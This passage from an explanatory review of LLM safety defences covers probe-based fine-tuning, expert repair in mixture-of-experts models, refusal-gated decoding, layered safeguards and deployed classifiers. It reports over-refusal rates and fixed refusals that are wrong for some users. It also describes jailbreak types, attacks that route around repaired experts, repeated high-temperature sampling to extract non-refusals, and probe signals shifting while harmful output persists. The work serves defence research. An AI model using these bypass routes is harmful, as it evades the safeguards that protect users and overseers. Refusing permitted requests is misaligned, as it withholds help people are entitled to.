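Training against an internal signal can also change the signal without stopping the harmful output. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports that when a fixed probe supplied the training signal, models' activations shifted across the probe's boundary, but the models kept producing mostly harmful text. Harm could still be read from the activations, but no longer where the fixed probe measured it. HARC recalculates its directions every 200 training steps, which may help prevent this. Another way to act on the link between harm and refusal is to train at random depths, which made one looped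 model's early refusals more selective.

### When training sends requests around the fault

A model can also become safer without any repair to the parts that failed. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found evidence of this in OLMoE, whose routers send each token to eight of the 64 experts in a layer. (This kind of routing selects experts and is not the same as choosing a response.)

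The researchers fine-tuned the whole model to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then made the trained model use the original model's choice of experts while it read each prompt. If training had repaired the experts, the model should have stayed safe. They ran the same test on a model trained with their own method, which repairs selected experts. The table gives the share of harmless replies under three kinds of attack:

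| Attack | Original model | Ordinary training | With original routing | Expert repair | With original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured text | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Fictional scenario | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Much of the benefit of ordinary training apparently came from sending requests to different experts. The model remained safer than the original even with the old routing, so the training also changed what the experts did.

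The repair method identifies experts that are active more often when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses the plain version. It trains only those experts, about 10 to 15 percent of each layer, with the router fixed, and then trains the router to treat disguised requests more like plain ones. Resetting the repaired experts to their original state cut the share of harmless replies from 100 to 31 percent, while resetting the same number of random experts left it at 92 percent.

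The routing test somewhat favours this method. Ordinary training adapts the router and experts to each other, so forcing the old routing on the model may break useful coordination as well as expose a shortcut. The repair method trains its experts under fixed routing. The weakness still matters in practice, because an attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 60 percent of the time after ordinary training and 12 percent after expert repair.

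Expert repair does not seem to fix a general detection or decision stage. Liang and colleagues repaired Qwen3-30B-A3B using only persuasion attacks. The repaired model gave harmless replies to every persuasion attack, but to only 0 and 6 percent of the other two kinds of attack. It resisted all three kinds only when the repair included examples of each. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5 percent to between 9 and 24 percent after repair, though ordinary training raised it to at least 50 percent.

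### Keeping a refusal the model was about to give

Execution is harder to strengthen directly, since amplifying the late components that produce refusals damaged the text Sarvam-30B generated. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) leave these components unchanged and protect refusals from randomness in decoding.

Chat software usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

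p(word) ∝ exp(z / T)

where z is the word's logit. Suppose "I" has a logit of 4 and "Here" has a logit of 0, and the model considers no other words. At T = 1, "Here" has a probability of 1.8 percent. At T = 2, it has a probability of 11.9 percent. Higher temperatures make stories and ideas more varied, but they also give a model that would normally refuse more chances to start an answer.

Refusal-gated decoding first has the model write a few words, always choosing the most likely next one. If they match the start of a known refusal, the model finishes that refusal as its reply. As soon as they stop matching, the software discards them and samples a reply in the usual way. Across seven models at a sampling temperature of 2, this method raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent.

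The gain is larger when a user tries repeatedly. With ordinary sampling, 14.5 to 38.2 percent of the prompts a model would normally refuse got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts, depending on the model. Refusal-gated decoding lowered this to between 1.5 and 11.9 percent. For prompts the model did not refuse, it added 2.2 to 4.3 percent to the typical waiting time.

Howard and colleagues also tried a version that uses a probe at the last token of the prompt and skips the trial words when the outcome is clear. This version added at most 0.5 percent to the waiting time. In Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" became the most likely next word only at layer 22 or 23 of 28, but a probe could predict refusal before the model had written anything. So a defence that protects the wording of a refusal can use signals from earlier in the computation.

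This method adds no protection when a model would answer a harmful request anyway. It also preserves wrongful refusals as faithfully as correct ones.

### Choosing a reminder from two scores

For one defence, Weng and colleagues trained a classifier on the measurements behind their perception and decision scores, keeping each layer's value separate. Before the model starts its reply, the classifier predicts whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Depending on these predictions, the defence adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither.

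The table shows average results for eight models:

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Risky-looking harmless requests refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 0.00% | 88.73% | 61.57% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30.45% | 2.90% | 85.24% | 39.53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.58% | 1.08% | 92.53% | 40.06% |
| Chosen by perception score | 39.94% | 0.00% | 74.32% | 38.09% |
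| Chosen by decision score | 37.15% | 0.26% | 67.47% | 34.96% |
| Chosen by both | 35.17% | 0.13% | 55.72% | 30.34% |

The error rates are high because the researchers chose harmful requests that each model had already answered and risky-looking harmless ones that it had already refused. The results measure how well the method corrects known failures, not how often it would fail in normal use. They also leave out harmful requests that the model correctly refuses. If the classifier misjudged one of those and added a reminder to be helpful, the model could give a harmful answer that the table would not count.

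Using both scores clearly worked better than using either one, mainly because it prevented more wrongful refusals. This fits the idea that the two scores measure different things, but a classifier often does better with more measurements even if they all come from the same process. Adding the same number of extra measurements from attention alone would be a useful comparison.

The average also weights all three kinds of error equally. A developer who cared only about preventing harmful answers would prefer Llama Guard 3 or the fixed safety reminder.

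### How much do extra layers add?

Developers often combine safeguards in a layered defence, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests, and their misses are independent. The chance that all three miss the same request is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of harmful requests defeat all three layers for the same reason. Each layer still misses 10 percent overall, so it misses about 5.3 percent of the remaining requests. If those other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

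0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 percent. This is 50 times as high as before, although each layer on its own is just as good.

Extra layers can also cause more false alarms. If any of three layers can stop a request, and each wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless requests, together they stop between 1 percent (if all three always stop the same ones) and 3 percent (if no two ever stop the same one). Out of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, the three layers could stop nearly 30,000 harmless ones.

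Defences at different stages of one model are unlikely to fail independently. Latent Guard and SALO read the model's representation of harm, HARC works best where that representation already exists, and refusal-gated decoding preserves only refusals that the model would give anyway. All of them may fail on a request that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. Combining them should help more when the model recognises the harm but answers anyway, because a detector may still catch the request.

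Attackers can keep searching for requests that defeat every layer, so a low joint miss rate on a fixed set of attacks may not last once they know what the layers are.

Checking the answer as well as the request should make the defences more independent of each other, because the two contain different text. In HARC's measurements, the harm signal often returned once the model began writing a harmful answer. A separate model with different training could also catch requests that the first one fails to recognise as harmful. To measure how much each layer adds, researchers would have to run all of them on the same attacks and count the requests that get past every one.

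### Safeguards on deployed models

Some developers already combine internal and external detectors. Anthropic's first design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models to check prompts and answers. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of a sample of real conversations and required 23.7 percent more computation.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier, based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the whole exchange. The system then combines their scores:

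z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The company ran this system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Because the probe alone cannot refuse a request, its many false alarms use some computing time but do not affect users. However, the second classifier does not check what the probe misses. If the first check missed 10 percent of harmful requests, the whole system would miss at least 10 percent, however good the second check was.

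Anthropic also paid people to attack four versions of the system. A serious failure was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Computing cost of safeguards, relative to first row | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
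| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that safety improved. The newest system's failure rate is based on one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. If that system were no safer than the oldest, we would expect 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and would see one or none about 12 percent of the time. The attackers also knew more attacks by then, which would bias the comparison against the newest system.

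The study provides some of the best evidence on whether defences fail independently. On about 7,000 attacked exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well. A defence inside the model can therefore add protection that a second external classifier does not, but these results provide little evidence on whether separate stages inside the model fail independently.

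Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score +5, and the other 9,990 tokens in a prompt each score −1. The average is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the prompt would classify the prompt as harmless. A probe that keeps the highest score would return +5. One of their designs takes the maximum of each of several learned scores and adds these maximums together, much as SALO keeps its strongest signals.

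Kramár and colleagues also paired a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe clears or flags a request when it is confident and sends only uncertain cases to Gemini. In their tests, the pair made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Unlike Anthropic's first check, the probe can flag a request by itself, so its false alarms affect users directly. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

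Anthropic has also used classifiers to offer one model at two levels of access. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that the earlier Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model and work on cutting-edge AI. When the classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reports that this lowered Fable's performance on cyber tests to about that of Opus 4.8, far below that of Mythos 5.

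Covering so many topics leads to more false alarms. According to Natural 20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of Fable sessions switched to the older model on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent of traffic refused in the earlier trial, because a session can include many exchanges and Fable's classifiers cover far more than weapons. But it does show how much false alarms depend on what a developer chooses to restrict. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the switch. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the restrictions on risky cyber work but allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

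### Is a good detector enough?

These deployed systems suggest an argument against defending each stage. If a detector reliably recognises harmful requests, the software can return a fixed refusal, whatever the model would have decided or written. The developer then needs to improve and test only the detector.

Bosco and Srinivasan directly support this view with a defence that adds a refusal direction to a model's activations whenever a linear detector flags the prompt. In Falcon-Mamba, it reduced the success rates of three kinds of attack from 98.0 to 5.0 percent, from 81.5 to 30.0 percent and from 87.0 to 16.5 percent. Adding the direction on every prompt, without a detector, gave the same attack success rates, but the model refused 86 percent of harmless prompts that looked risky. With the detector it refused 12 percent, the same as with no defence.

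Those harmless prompts were an easy test because the detector had been trained on prompts from the same source. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the model refused 46.3 percent with steering and 47.5 percent when the same detector triggered a fixed refusal instead. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that steering does not strengthen the defence.

A fixed refusal might have stopped more attacks, because it doesn't rely on steering to make the model refuse. The attack that still succeeded 30.0 percent of the time did so whether steering was applied to every prompt or only to flagged ones. The detector had therefore probably flagged nearly all of that attack's prompts, and the steering had failed to produce a refusal.

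The case for this simpler design is strong for a narrow category such as weapons, where the developer wants a refusal every time. The developer still needs to train the model to refuse, because the detector will miss some requests and the model may refuse a few of those itself, and because people who download the model's weights can leave out an external detector.

A fixed refusal is much less suitable when the right response depends on the details. OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards answers that explain a topic in general terms and leave out usable detail, which a fixed refusal can't do. A fixed refusal would also be the wrong reply to someone who discloses thoughts of suicide, even if the detector had detected the danger.
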